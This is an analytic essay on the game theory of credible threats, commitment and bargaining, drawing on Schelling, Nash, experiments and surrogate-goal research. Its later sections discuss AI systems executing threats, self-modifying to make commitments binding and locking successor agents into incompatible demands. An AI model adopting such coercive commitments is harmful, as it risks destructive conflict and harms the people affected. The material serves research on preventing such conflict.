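A threatener who wants revenge doesn't see carrying out her threat as a pure loss. She will do it if a refusal makes hurting the target worth more than 1 to her. Schelling notes that people can fake such a motive, though the option is probably "most readily available to the truly revengeful". President Nixon told Henry Kissinger that it would be good if the Russians and the North Vietnamese thought he was out of control and might use nuclear weapons, but according to Slantchev the ploy didn't work.

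Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, a working paper still in draft, propose a way for a threat to produce the anger that makes it credible. In standard game theory a player's payoff depends only on how the game ends. In their model it also depends on what she expected. Her frustration is the amount she expected to receive before the other player moved, minus the most she can still get, or zero if that difference is negative. She then maximises

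own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money,

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes her want to hurt him.

In the running game, a threatener who expects the target to give in expects a payoff of 3. If he refuses, she can get at most 0, so her frustration is 3. Backing down is then worth 0 to her and executing the threat is worth −1 + 30θ, so she executes it if θ is above 1/30. If she had expected a refusal, she would feel no frustration and would back down. A threat can therefore make itself credible, provided it leads both players to expect that he will give in. But the model also has an equilibrium in which neither player takes the threat seriously or gets angry, so one needs evidence on whether threats do change expectations.

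Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. In one version, the first player could accept $7 and leave the second player $13, or grab $17 and leave him $3. After a grab, the second player could accept or punish, and punishing left both with nothing. Participants changed partners across the 20 rounds, and the cost of punishing varied from $1 to $5. In half the sessions, the second player could send a short message before the first player's choice or, in a longer version of the game, after an initial grab. If people cared only about money, nobody would punish and the messages would make no difference.

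Even without messages, second players punished 30 per cent of grabs. In the shorter game the rate fell from 65 per cent when punishing cost $1 to 8 per cent when it cost $5. With messages, first players shared 58 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent, but the overall rate of punishment was still 30 per cent. In the shorter game, second players who had sent a threat punished 43 per cent of grabs, compared with 18 per cent for those who had sent another message.

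The gap between 43 and 18 per cent doesn't prove that threatening makes people more willing to punish, because those who already meant to punish may have been the ones who sent threats. Second players who described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers did send more threats. The link between threatening and punishing remains when Dufwenberg and colleagues compare each participant's behaviour across rounds, so stable differences in personality can't explain all of it. But participants might still send threats only in rounds when they already intend to punish.

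The participants' stated expectations are more informative, because they also cover rounds in which nobody grabbed. In the shorter game, second players put their own chance of punishing at 38 per cent on average without messages and 45 per cent with them. First players' estimates of that chance rose from 41 to 60 per cent. So the messages seem to have raised first players' expectation of punishment much more than second players' intention to punish.

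A first player who cares only about money should share only if he thinks the chance of punishment exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 53 to 67 per cent depending on the round. Sharing was often sensible given what first players believed. But second players carried out only 43 per cent of their threats, so first players would have earned more on average by not sharing.

### Leaving execution to chance

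Some threats are too terrible for anyone to carry out deliberately. Schelling imagines telling a companion in a boat to row, or "I'll tip the boat over and drown us both". The companion won't believe this, but will have reason to worry if the speaker starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over.

In the running game, the threatener could commit herself to a lottery that executes the threat with probability 3/10 after a refusal, which is just enough to make the target give in. After a refusal, the lottery would lower her payoff by 0.3 on average, compared with 1 if she were committed to certain execution. She would still rather cancel the lottery than let it run, so she still needs commitment, though to a smaller expected loss. This is why Schelling insists that the outcome be partly beyond her control. Keeping the target unsure whether she will choose to execute doesn't help, because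 he can guess that she would prefer not to.

His ideal device is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and might start a war each time. Nobody can stop it until the other side complies. Suppose that in the running game it executes the threat with probability h on each spin. A target who never gives in will almost certainly lose 10 in the end, so he does better to pay 3, and delay only adds to the risk. If he complies after one spin, the threatener expects

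3(1 − h) − h = 3 − 4h.

She gets almost the full 3 if h is tiny, but if h is above 3/4 she would do better never to switch the box on. In ordinary deterrence, an unnecessarily large threat does no harm as long as it works, but here the danger begins before the target can comply, so a smaller threat is better.

Schelling thought that governments could create such risks without a box, for example by sending an armoured column towards Berlin. In a crisis, a government's decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, on delegated authority or on a false alarm, so neither side can be sure of stopping in time. It is unclear how far this goes, because in many nuclear crises someone would still have had to order the final step, and that person would have had the same reasons as our threatener to back down. Chance makes the threat credible only to the extent that the harm could happen without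 such an order.

### Why the target must also expect to be spared

A target who is certain that the threatener will execute after a refusal may still refuse, if he thinks she will hurt him anyway. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, gives a coercive threat two tasks. It must persuade the opponent that violence is likely enough if he doesn't comply, and it must make fighting unpleasant enough compared with what he is asked to concede. In the running game, these conditions combine into the requirement that 10q be at least 3. But if there is also a probability s that he suffers the harm after giving in, he loses 3 + 10s by complying and 10q by refusing. He gives in only if

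q − s ≥ 3/10.

If q is 1/2, for example, he refuses as soon as s is above 1/5.

In a single round of the running game this condition is easy to meet, because the threatener gains nothing by hurting someone who has already paid. Carrying out the threat would leave her worse off, which makes her threat hard to believe but her assurance easy to believe. Some ways of making the threat credible weaken the assurance. If she enjoys hurting the target whether or not he pays, both q and s are close to 1, and he has no reason to pay. Frustration of the kind Dufwenberg and colleagues describe is more useful to her, because it disappears if he gives in.

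The target's assurances can also fail. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both may search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner to silence. If the prisoner has done something that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it to the kidnapper. If he hasn't, he might commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

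It is much harder to promise credibly not to make further demands, since the threatener may lose nothing by asking again. If the target expects four demands of 3 each, he would lose 12 by giving in to all of them, so he does better to refuse the first and lose 10. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that this helps to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce weaker states. Power makes a country's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a strong country can easily make further demands. In 2002 and 2003, for instance, Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply with American demands if he thought the United States would try to overthrow him regardless. They suggest that powerful states can compensate by building a reputation for restraint.

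Cebul and colleagues tested the argument in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers. Some read that China was the stronger power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands, and others that it had then pressed Vietnam for more. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a record of restraint made the assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurances. Because members of the public were responding to a hypothetical case, the results are better evidence of how people reason than of what governments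 do.

### Is backward induction the right test?

One objection to backward induction is that it assumes players will stay rational even after they have done something irrational. Slantchev gives an example in which Israel and the Palestinians take turns choosing whether to stop or continue a peace process that exchanges land for security. If Israel stops at once, it gets 1 and the Palestinians get 0. If both sides continue to the end, each gets 5. But at the last step Israel can get 6 by stopping, and at every earlier step the side whose turn it is does better by stopping if it expects the other to stop next. By backward induction, the process therefore never starts.

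Pettit and Sugden questioned this kind of reasoning in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989). Israel's decision to stop depends on what the Palestinians would do if it continued. But according to the theory a rational player never continues, so if Israel did, the Palestinians might reasonably stop assuming that it was rational in that sense. They might then continue too, which could make it sensible for Israel to continue in the first place. One can reply, in the spirit of Selten's trembles, that each unexpected move is an isolated mistake. That is plausible after one such move, but much less so after nine price wars in a row in the chain-store game.

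The objection is therefore strongest against repeated and gradual threats. It has little force against the single threat in the running game. There the threatener moves only once, and the target's earlier refusal is what the theory predicts from a rational player, so nothing has cast doubt on anyone's rationality.

Another objection applies even to a single threat. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to adopt a plan to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. If the target can tell which kind of threatener he faces, one who sticks to her plans gets 3 in the running game, while one who always reconsiders gets 0. Gregory Kavka disagreed because he thought it could be rational to form an intention that would be irrational to act on.

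Gauthier later narrowed his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), holding that following through on a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. A threatener who executes after a refusal fails this test, because she gets −1 and would have got 0 without making the threat. Keeping her promise to spare a target who has paid passes it, since she still has his 3 units. On this view, a rational agent can be relied on to keep assurances of that sort but not to carry out a failed threat. A policy of threatening many people might still pass. If nine targets in ten give in and she executes against the tenth, she averages 2.6 per target. But later targets then give her a reason to execute, as they do with reputation.

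Even on Gauthier's original view, the target must be able to recognise a threatener who sticks to her plans. Her disposition to do so then works as a commitment device and must meet the same conditions as any other.

Experiments also count against backward induction as a prediction of what people will do, at least if their payoffs are measured in money. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton (2020) cites the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Backward induction predicts that the proposer will offer as little as possible and the other player will accept, but people typically reject unfair splits. Clifton treats such a rejection as equivalent to executing the threat in a one-off threat game.

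These results may reflect people's payoffs more than their reasoning. In the model of Dufwenberg and colleagues, angry players still choose what is best for them at each step, and they punish because they care about more than money. So backward induction seems a reasonable test of whether a single threat is credible, as long as the payoffs include everything the threatener cares about. It is much less reliable over a long series of threats, where small doubts about her character can overturn its prediction.

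### Threats between AI systems

Clifton's agenda describes several ways AI systems might come to execute threats, even though subgame perfection rules this out for rational agents who meet only once. In repeated interactions, a system may earn credibility by doing what it said it would do. A system may also behave like a human, either because people still take part in its decisions or because training among other agents has given it something like the human tendency to punish unfair treatment. Finally, a system may convince its opponent that it has made backing down impossible or attached a penalty to it.

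Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems may be unusually good at commitment, because they could modify themselves or let others inspect how they work. But AI may also make credibility harder. Humans have evolved signs of anger that are hard to fake, and AI systems lack them. A system that others can't interpret may also struggle to convince them that it has committed to anything.

Even full access to a program may not make its threat credible. Clifton imagines two robots that read each other's source code before each presses a button. Unless they can verify that the code controls the button, neither can be sure that the other will do what its code specifies. In the running game, a target who has read a program that always carries out the threat should still refuse if he thinks there is less than a 3/10 chance that this program will make the decision.

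The agenda presents most of this as research questions and doesn't estimate how likely any of these routes is. When discussing surrogate goals, it represents the threat in a payoff table, but acknowledges in a footnote that the table is "over-simplifying" because it assumes that threats are credible.

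## Bargaining when both sides can commit

In the running game, the target can only accept or refuse a fixed demand of 3 units, and most of the means of commitment described so far belong to the threatener. Real bargainers usually argue about the size of the demand too, and the target can also commit to refusing. If the demand can vary, the assumption that the threatener will execute the threat determines how much the target hands over. If both sides can commit, the result also depends on who commits first and on what the other side can see.

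### Nash's threats and demands

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where the players can threaten each other. First, each player chooses what he will do if they fail to agree. They learn each other's threats, and then each names the payoff he demands. Both players get what they demanded if the two demands are compatible, and otherwise both must carry out their threats.

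Nash's model relies on commitment in two places. He assumes that any agreement is enforceable, so a threatener can't collect the money and do the harm anyway. He also requires players to carry out their threats when their demands are incompatible, because a player generally wouldn't want to carry out a threat for its own sake. The same reasoning underlies backward induction.

Without this second premise, the players would not be bound by their threats. If the negotiation failed, each would do whatever suited him best at that point, and because both would know this while they bargained, the threats would have no effect. With the premise, the chosen threats determine exactly what each player gets if the talks fail. This pair of payoffs is the fallback, also called the disagreement point, and the rest of the negotiation only has to divide what the players gain by reaching an agreement.

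Many divisions are still possible. Suppose the fallback in the running game is the executed threat, (−10, −1), and the players negotiate over the payment R. If the threatener demands 7 and the target offers 7, neither can do better by changing only their own position, because a higher demand or a lower offer would trigger the threat. The same is true of any payment between −1 and 10.

Nash's 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* gives two ways to select a single division. The first lists properties that a reasonable solution should have and shows that only one solution has them all. The second models the negotiation itself. Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* that Nash slightly perturbed the set of feasible agreements and showed that only one division survives as the perturbation shrinks to zero.

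At a payment of 3, the threatener would lose 4 from a breakdown (from 3 down to −1) and the target would lose 7 (from −3 down to −10). Suppose the players aren't quite sure which demands are compatible, and pressing for another 0.1 adds two percentage points to the risk of breakdown. The threatener presses because she gains 0.1 for an expected loss of 0.08. The target doesn't, because he would save 0.1 for an expected loss of 0.14. The payment therefore rises until both would lose the same amount from a breakdown.

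### What the threat is worth

The selected division, called the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two players' gains over the fallback. The target gains 10 − R by paying R instead of suffering the harm, and the threatener gains R + 1, so the solution maximises

(10 − R)(R + 1) = 10 + 9R − R².

This is largest at R = 4.5, where each player gains 5.5. In general,

R = (T − C)/2,

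as long as T is larger than C.

If the threatener would not execute the threat, the fallback is (0, 0), and any payment above zero leaves the target worse off than no agreement. In Abreu and Pearce's statement of the solution, if no agreement makes both players better off than the fallback, the solution is the efficient outcome that leaves neither worse off, which here is R = 0. The whole payment of 4.5 therefore comes from the assumption that the threatener is bound to execute. If execution is possible but not certain, the fallback lies between (0, 0) and the fallback under certain execution.

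The formula also makes C matter. When the demand was fixed, C did not affect the table's equilibria, so Schelling could reject the idea that a threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. In Nash's model that idea is correct. If C were 5, the payment would fall to 2.5, and if C were 10 or more, the threat would be worthless to her. A more harmful threat can also be worse for her. If she could instead do harm of 30 at a cost to herself of 25, she would again get only 2.5, so she should keep the original threat.

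The target can make threats too. Suppose that if the talks fail, he can reduce the threatener's payoff by 6 while losing 2 himself. The fallback becomes (−12, −7), and the payment falls from 4.5 to 2.5. With freely transferable money, the payment is always half the difference between her fallback payoff and his. She wants this difference to be as large as possible and he wants it as small as possible, so their interests are directly opposed when they choose threats, although both want to avoid a breakdown.

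Nash reduces the bargaining to a single choice of threats, after which his bargaining solution determines the payment. He showed that the game of choosing threats has an equilibrium, and Abreu and Pearce note that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. It doesn't matter who chooses first, because the game is strictly competitive and each player has a threat that secures their share whatever the other does.

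A binding threat could extract more than 4.5 if the threatener could also commit to a take-it-or-leave-it demand. She could then ask for anything below 10, and the target would pay. She gets less in Nash's game because the target makes his own demand at the same time, and she can't commit to hers first. But once both players have made their demands, Nash's rules hold them to those demands, even if the demands clash and both players would like to try again.

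### Threats that must be credible at each stage

If nothing binds the threatener, the one-off game gives R = 0. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier 2002) reaches the same result in a model where the threatener can commit neither to executing the threat after a refusal nor to holding back after a payment. If executing it would leave her worse off, she can't extract any money. If executing it would benefit her, she may do so even after the target has paid. Success then depends on whether she can repeat the threat after a payment, since that gives her something to lose by executing it.

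Threats that would hurt the side that carries them out can still work in a longer relationship. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, model wage talks in which a union decides each period whether to strike. A strike costs the union the wages it would have earned under the old contract. Both sides are fully rational and know everything relevant about each other, yet there are subgame-perfect equilibria in which the union strikes for several periods before the two sides settle.

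A rational union can strike even when nothing commits it to doing so, because later bargaining depends on whether it went through with the strike. If the union skips a strike that both sides expected, they switch to an equilibrium in which it never strikes and wages stay low. Players can punish an attempt to settle early in the same way, by switching to an equilibrium that is worse for whoever made the attempt. Strikes can therefore go on even though both sides would gain from an immediate agreement.

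Suppose the threatener in the running game meets the same target every day until they sign a contract for daily payments of 3. On any day he refuses, she can harm him at the usual loss to herself. If he refuses and she does not harm him, both expect no harm and no payment from then on. If each day counts δ times as much to her as the day before, she is willing to execute the threat whenever δ is at least 1/4, by the same arithmetic as for a reputation with many targets. There is still an equilibrium in which he never expects her to execute the threat and she never does.

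Requiring credibility at every stage limits threats but doesn't always make them worthless. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) study two players who take turns proposing how to split a surplus of 1 per period. After each rejection, they play a separate game that determines their payoffs for that period, and then the other player makes an offer.

In one of their examples, this separate game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 0.4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, he loses 0.2 and the other gets 0.6. In one equilibrium, the players always defect after a rejection and, if they are very patient, split the surplus almost equally. In another, only player 1 cooperates each time player 2 rejects an offer. Player 2 then makes up for player 1's loss of 0.2 in the next offer and still comes out 0.4 ahead. This makes rejection more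 attractive to player 2, whose share rises to about 0.7.

In their other example, cooperating alone lowers a player's own payoff by 1.1 and raises the other player's by 0.9. Player 2 would now have to give up more than he gained to compensate player 1, so player 1 has no reason to cooperate. In the only remaining equilibrium, the players agree at once on the ordinary shares. Cooperating helps the other player, while carrying out a threat harms him, but both raise the question of whether later bargaining can compensate a player for lowering his own payoff during a disagreement.

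Harold Houba and Wilko Bolt have compared bargaining with and without binding threats more directly. They use "threats" broadly, for all the actions negotiators can take outside the talks, such as strikes and trade wars. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt 1997) replaces Nash's single round of demands with alternating offers and adds a risk that the talks break down for good. Its results differ from the standard ones both for Nash's game and for a version without commitment. Houba and Bolt can recover the standard results by adding assumptions, which suggests that the standard analysis relied on them implicitly. Their later book, *Credible threats in negotiations* (2002), treats "optimal threats with commitment" and "credible threats without commitment" as separate subjects.

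Abreu and Pearce reached Nash's answer without binding anyone to a threat. Their players interact repeatedly and can at any time sign an enforceable contract for the rest of the game. Without further assumptions, almost any efficient division is possible. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. Ordinary players start by imitating one of these types, and each waits for the other to concede. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks to zero, each player can secure almost exactly her payoff in Nash's threat game by demanding her Nash share in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out her Nash threat while she waits.

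If the example game were repeated over a long period and the players could transfer money freely, this would mean a payment of 4.5 per period. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) describes the enforcement of threats as "much less problematic" in a repeated game than in Nash's static setting. I think this supports Nash's number for ongoing disputes, but not for a single threat, where the threatener has no later rounds in which to benefit from persistence. Even in ongoing disputes, the support depends on enforceable contracts and on some initial chance that a player really is the stubborn type worth imitating.

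### Who commits first

The demand is again 3, and each side has one chance to make an irreversible commitment. The threatener can commit to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, and the target can commit to refusing.

When commitments are visible, the player who commits first gets their way, as in the earlier examples, because the other player adapts to that commitment. The target gives in to a threatener who has already committed, and the threatener doesn't commit to a threat against a target who is already bound to refuse.

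If both sides commit at the same time, or in secret, neither can adapt to the other's commitment. Each might expect the other to yield, so one could commit to refusing while the other commits to carrying out its threat.

| Timing | What happens | Payoffs (target, threatener) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener first, target sees it | She commits and he gives in | −3, 3 |
| Target first, threatener sees it | He commits to refusing and she doesn't commit | 0, 0 |
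| At the same time, or unseen | Both may commit, only one, or neither | Any cell of the table, including −10, −1 |

A one-shot payoff table with a column for "threaten and commit" assumes that the commitment is binding and that the target can't see it when he chooses. If commitments are visible and nobody makes mistakes, the players never reach the cell that an ideal surrogate goal changes.

The clash is possible in the one-shot table, but it does not occur in any Nash equilibrium. If the target refuses with any probability above zero, the threatener strictly prefers not to commit, so she never executes the threat. If he never refuses, she never has to execute it. A clash in the running game therefore requires at least one player to be wrong about the other, for example because they are playing different equilibria.

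It also matters whether the players learn of each other's commitments before the target answers. Suppose they decide at the same time whether to commit, and then each sees what the other has done. An uncommitted target will give in to a committed threatener, and an uncommitted threatener will back down if the target refuses.

| Target | Threatener commits to execute | Threatener stays free |
|---|---|---|
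| Commits to refuse | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Stays free | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Now the target's payoffs are the ones that tie. Staying free gives him the same payoff as committing if the threatener hasn't committed, and a better one if she has, so committing to refuse is weakly dominated. If he stays free, she does best to commit, and he pays 3. Deleting weakly dominated plans removed the threat in the plan table, but here it removes the target's commitment to refuse and leaves the threat in place. Predicting who wins by weak dominance therefore requires knowing exactly when each side can see the other's commitment.

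### Commitments that the other side sees imperfectly

Moving first is an advantage only because the other side can see the move. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that even a tiny chance that the second player misreads the move can destroy this advantage. If neither player randomises, the equilibrium outcomes are then the same as if both had moved at once.

Suppose that committing lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.01 and that the target misreads her choice one time in a hundred. If he is certain that she commits, he will treat any sign that she hasn't as a mistake and give in whatever he sees. But then she could raise her payoff by 0.01 by not committing, so she can't be certain to commit in equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, she doesn't commit and he refuses whatever he sees.

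This result disappears once the players can randomise. With the same numbers, there is an equilibrium in which she commits about 98 per cent of the time. He always gives in if he sees a commitment, and gives in more than 99 per cent of the time even if he doesn't, because he knows that his view could be wrong. She gets about 2.99, almost the full advantage of moving first. Slight noise therefore doesn't seem a good reason to dismiss a commitment, though if he could hardly tell whether she had committed, the situation would be close to the case where he sees nothing.

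### When commitments collide

In many disputes, unlike the running game, each side gains by committing if the other stays flexible, so a collision can occur in equilibrium. In *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009) study leaders who make public demands and suffer politically at home if they settle for less. Such commitments give a leader leverage even when the two sides know everything about each other and have nothing to signal, but war can follow when both leaders make them.

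In a simplified example, two countries dispute territory worth 10, and a war would leave each with 3. If neither leader makes a public pledge, they split the territory equally. A leader who pledges to get at least 6 loses 7 in domestic support if he accepts less. If only one leader pledges, the other does better to accept 4 than to fight. If both pledge, they fight, because no split satisfies both pledges and breaking a pledge would leave a leader worse off than war.

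In the equilibrium where both leaders behave alike, each pledges half the time and war breaks out one time in four. War occurs even though both leaders correctly judge each other's strength and the losses war would bring, because neither can tell, when pledging, whether the other is about to do the same. Tarar and Leventoğlu see this as one reason to negotiate in secret, where leaders have no public to commit themselves to.

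Making war less destructive can increase the total damage if it also makes leaders more willing to risk war, as it does in this example. If war left each country with nothing, each leader would pledge only a fifth of the time, and war would break out in 4 per cent of disputes instead of 25. The average combined loss would be 0.4, compared with 1 when war is milder.

Commitments can lead to an impasse even when they aren't certain to hold. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled bargainers who can revoke their commitments at a cost. They decide simultaneously whether to commit to a demand. Each then learns privately how costly it would be to back down, and decides whether to stand firm. Crawford showed that rational bargainers may attempt commitment even though they know it could lead to an impasse.

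Suppose two people are dividing 10 units and would otherwise take 5 each. Either can try to commit to a demand of 8, and each attempt has a one-half chance of holding. If only one attempt holds, that person gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both hold, they get nothing. If one person tries, the other averages 3.75 by trying too and 3.5 by staying flexible. If one person doesn't try, the other averages 6.5 by trying and gets 5 by staying flexible. Trying is therefore better in either case, but when both try, each averages 3.75 instead of the 5 they would get if neither tried.

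In this example, a bargainer would sometimes prefer to stay flexible if commitments held more than 60 per cent of the time, because a flexible bargainer still gets 2. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found that staying flexible no longer protects a bargainer when both sides can choose how much to demand. In their model, commitment has a small cost and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If q is below 1 and the cost is small enough, both sides try to claim everything and end in conflict with probability q², which is 81 per cent when q = 0.9. A flexible bargainer gets nothing if the other side successfully commits to claiming everything, so he might as well try to commit too, in case the other's attempt fails.

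The target in the running game has less reason to gamble like this. He loses 3 by giving in but risks losing 10 by committing to refuse, and he can safely refuse an uncommitted threatener without committing himself. But the closer her demand is to the full harm of 10, the less extra he risks by committing to refuse instead of giving in. A threatener who expects the target to have a chance to commit should probably not demand the largest payment the threat could support.

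Commitments that expire soon are less dangerous. In the model of Miettinen and Perea (2015), players take turns making offers, and before each round they can visibly commit to a share for that round only. If commitment costs are small and increase with the share, there is only one subgame-perfect outcome. As the number of possible rounds grows and the costs shrink to zero, the players divide the whole surplus, and the larger share goes to the player who makes the second offer, rather than the first as in the standard game without commitment.

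AI systems might make the more dangerous kind of commitment. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's. The two successors would then demand 120 per cent of the resource between them. Each lock-in is binding and eventually visible, but the other AI sees it too late to adapt.

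Faster verification would help, though perhaps less than expected. If each AI committed at a random moment during a day and verification took an hour, both would commit before seeing the other's demand about 8 per cent of the time. With a delay of one minute, this would fall to about 0.1 per cent. But the timing wouldn't be random, because each AI would want the other to see its demand before committing. Both would therefore rush to commit as early as possible, and even with a very short delay, neither might see the other's demand in time.

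The agenda also considers commitments that depend on each other. For example, an AI might commit to demand 60 per cent but to accept an equal split with any AI that has adopted the same rule. Two such AIs could both commit blindly and still avoid a conflict, as long as they could verify each other's rules before acting. The rule would also have to specify whether to accept 40 per cent or fight when the other AI had already committed unconditionally to demanding 60 per cent. If it accepted 40 per cent, the other AI would have gained from making its demand unconditional.

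## How surrogate goals work when threats are assumed to be credible

When two sides have committed to incompatible positions, neither can avoid the harm by giving way. A surrogate goal leaves those positions unchanged and makes the harm less serious. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the formal case for surrogate goals. They ask whether people who delegate a conflict can improve its outcome without first predicting how it would go.

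### The Demand Game

In the main example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can send its military or only its leader. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| Aliceland | Demand, military | Refrain, military | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, military | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
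| Refrain, military | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army in the field can invade one without, so both military options strictly dominate both leader options. That leaves the top-left quarter of the table, where each country wants to demand the desert while the other refrains. If both demand it, they fight a war and each gets −3.

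The two parliaments are the principals. Each appoints a commission to represent it, because it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country, without knowing what that will lead to. In one equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and war breaks out one time in sixteen, but Oesterheld and Conitzer don't assume that the commissions will play this equilibrium. Their later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), calls the choice between equilibria "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

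If the parliaments knew what the default was worth to each of them, they could agree on a lottery over peaceful outcomes that was worth more to both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why this often fails. The players may not know how the game would go, they may disagree about it, or each may claim to expect a win to get a better deal. If both countries expect a payoff of 2 in the Demand Game, no agreement can satisfy them both, because their payoffs never add up to more than 2.

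The parliaments can still tell both commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were war.

| Aliceland | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, leader | treated as −3, −3; really 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two countries could do this with contracts that pay each commission according to the payoffs it is supposed to care about. The commissions then face the same choice as before, but the worst outcome no longer harms either country.

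Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives reach when they play game G, and let u give the principals' own payoffs. Then G′ is an SPI on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every principal with certainty. This doesn't require anyone to know Π(G), but it does require some way of relating play in one game to play in the other.

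Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how the representatives play. The first is that deleting strictly dominated actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play isomorphic games in the same way once all such actions have been deleted. Two games are isomorphic if renaming actions and rescaling payoffs can turn one game into the other. Rescaling means multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

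In the Demand Game, the first assumption reduces the full table to its military quarter, and the second matches that quarter to the new table. Commissions that would have gone to war now send two leaders who both demand the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The payoffs for every other outcome stay the same. If the commissions played the equilibrium with a one-in-sixteen chance of war, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

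To show that the assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative has a book with one page for every kind of game that has no strictly dominated actions. In a new game, the representatives delete strictly dominated actions until none remain, then find the matching page and play the action written there. They satisfy both assumptions whatever actions the book contains. The page for the Demand Game could list war, in which case the new instructions would help every time.

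One possible objection to the second assumption is that people respond to labels as well as payoffs. The standard example is Schelling's focal points, which are solutions that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any such context as part of the game's description, and they assume that none of it matters. This is a strong assumption for surrogate goals, because the labels may be as different as a murder and a platinum sphere.

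The first assumption becomes implausible if representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly. It also cannot simply be extended to weakly dominated actions, because it would contradict itself whenever the result depended on the order in which actions were deleted.

### Instructions that depend on each other

If Aliceland left its army at home unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its own and get 5, and Aliceland would lose 5. Each parliament's instruction therefore has to depend on the other's.

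Game theorists study such instructions as programs that read each other before they act. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, both can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. The programs compare texts because two programs that simulated each other might never finish.

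In the Demand Game, both parliaments can submit an instruction to play the new game if the other instruction is analogous, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. A country that submits anything else gets at most 0, which it can get by sending its own army without demanding the desert. If the default is worth at least 0 to each country on average, neither gains by deviating. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that every SPI is the outcome of some program equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least the payoff that the others could limit that player to.

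The penalty for deviating is itself a threat. If Bobbesia deviates by sending its army to demand the desert, Aliceland gets −3 if its commission carries out the penalty and 0 if it refrains, so the commission carries it out only because its instructions are binding. The proof therefore assumes that threats are credible and uses them to enforce an agreement about how to fight.

The result also doesn't show that the parliaments would choose these instructions. Moshe Tennenholtz had already proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as the others' harshest punishment would. So an SPI is one equilibrium among many, although it has the advantage that both sides can see it is an improvement without predicting the default.

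### When only one side changes its instructions

A surrogate goal usually involves a change by the target alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if all players but one keep their original actions and payoffs.

In one example, two owners deploy robots that each choose one of two projects and share a resource. Robot 1 can steal from the resource or use it properly, and Robot 2 can guard it closely or allow free access. Stealing is always better for Robot 1's owner, so Robot 2 guards the resource. The robots then get (2, 4) if both choose the first project, (4, 2) if both choose the second, and (1, 1) if they choose differently.

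Suppose Robot 1's owner forbids theft and rewards her robot so that its choice of project looks exactly as it did before. Robot 2 now does better by allowing free access, and its choice of project also keeps its structure. The outcomes (2, 4) and (4, 2) become (3, 5) and (5, 3), and the two mismatches become (3, 2) and (2, 2). Both owners gain in every case, although Robot 2's owner has changed nothing.

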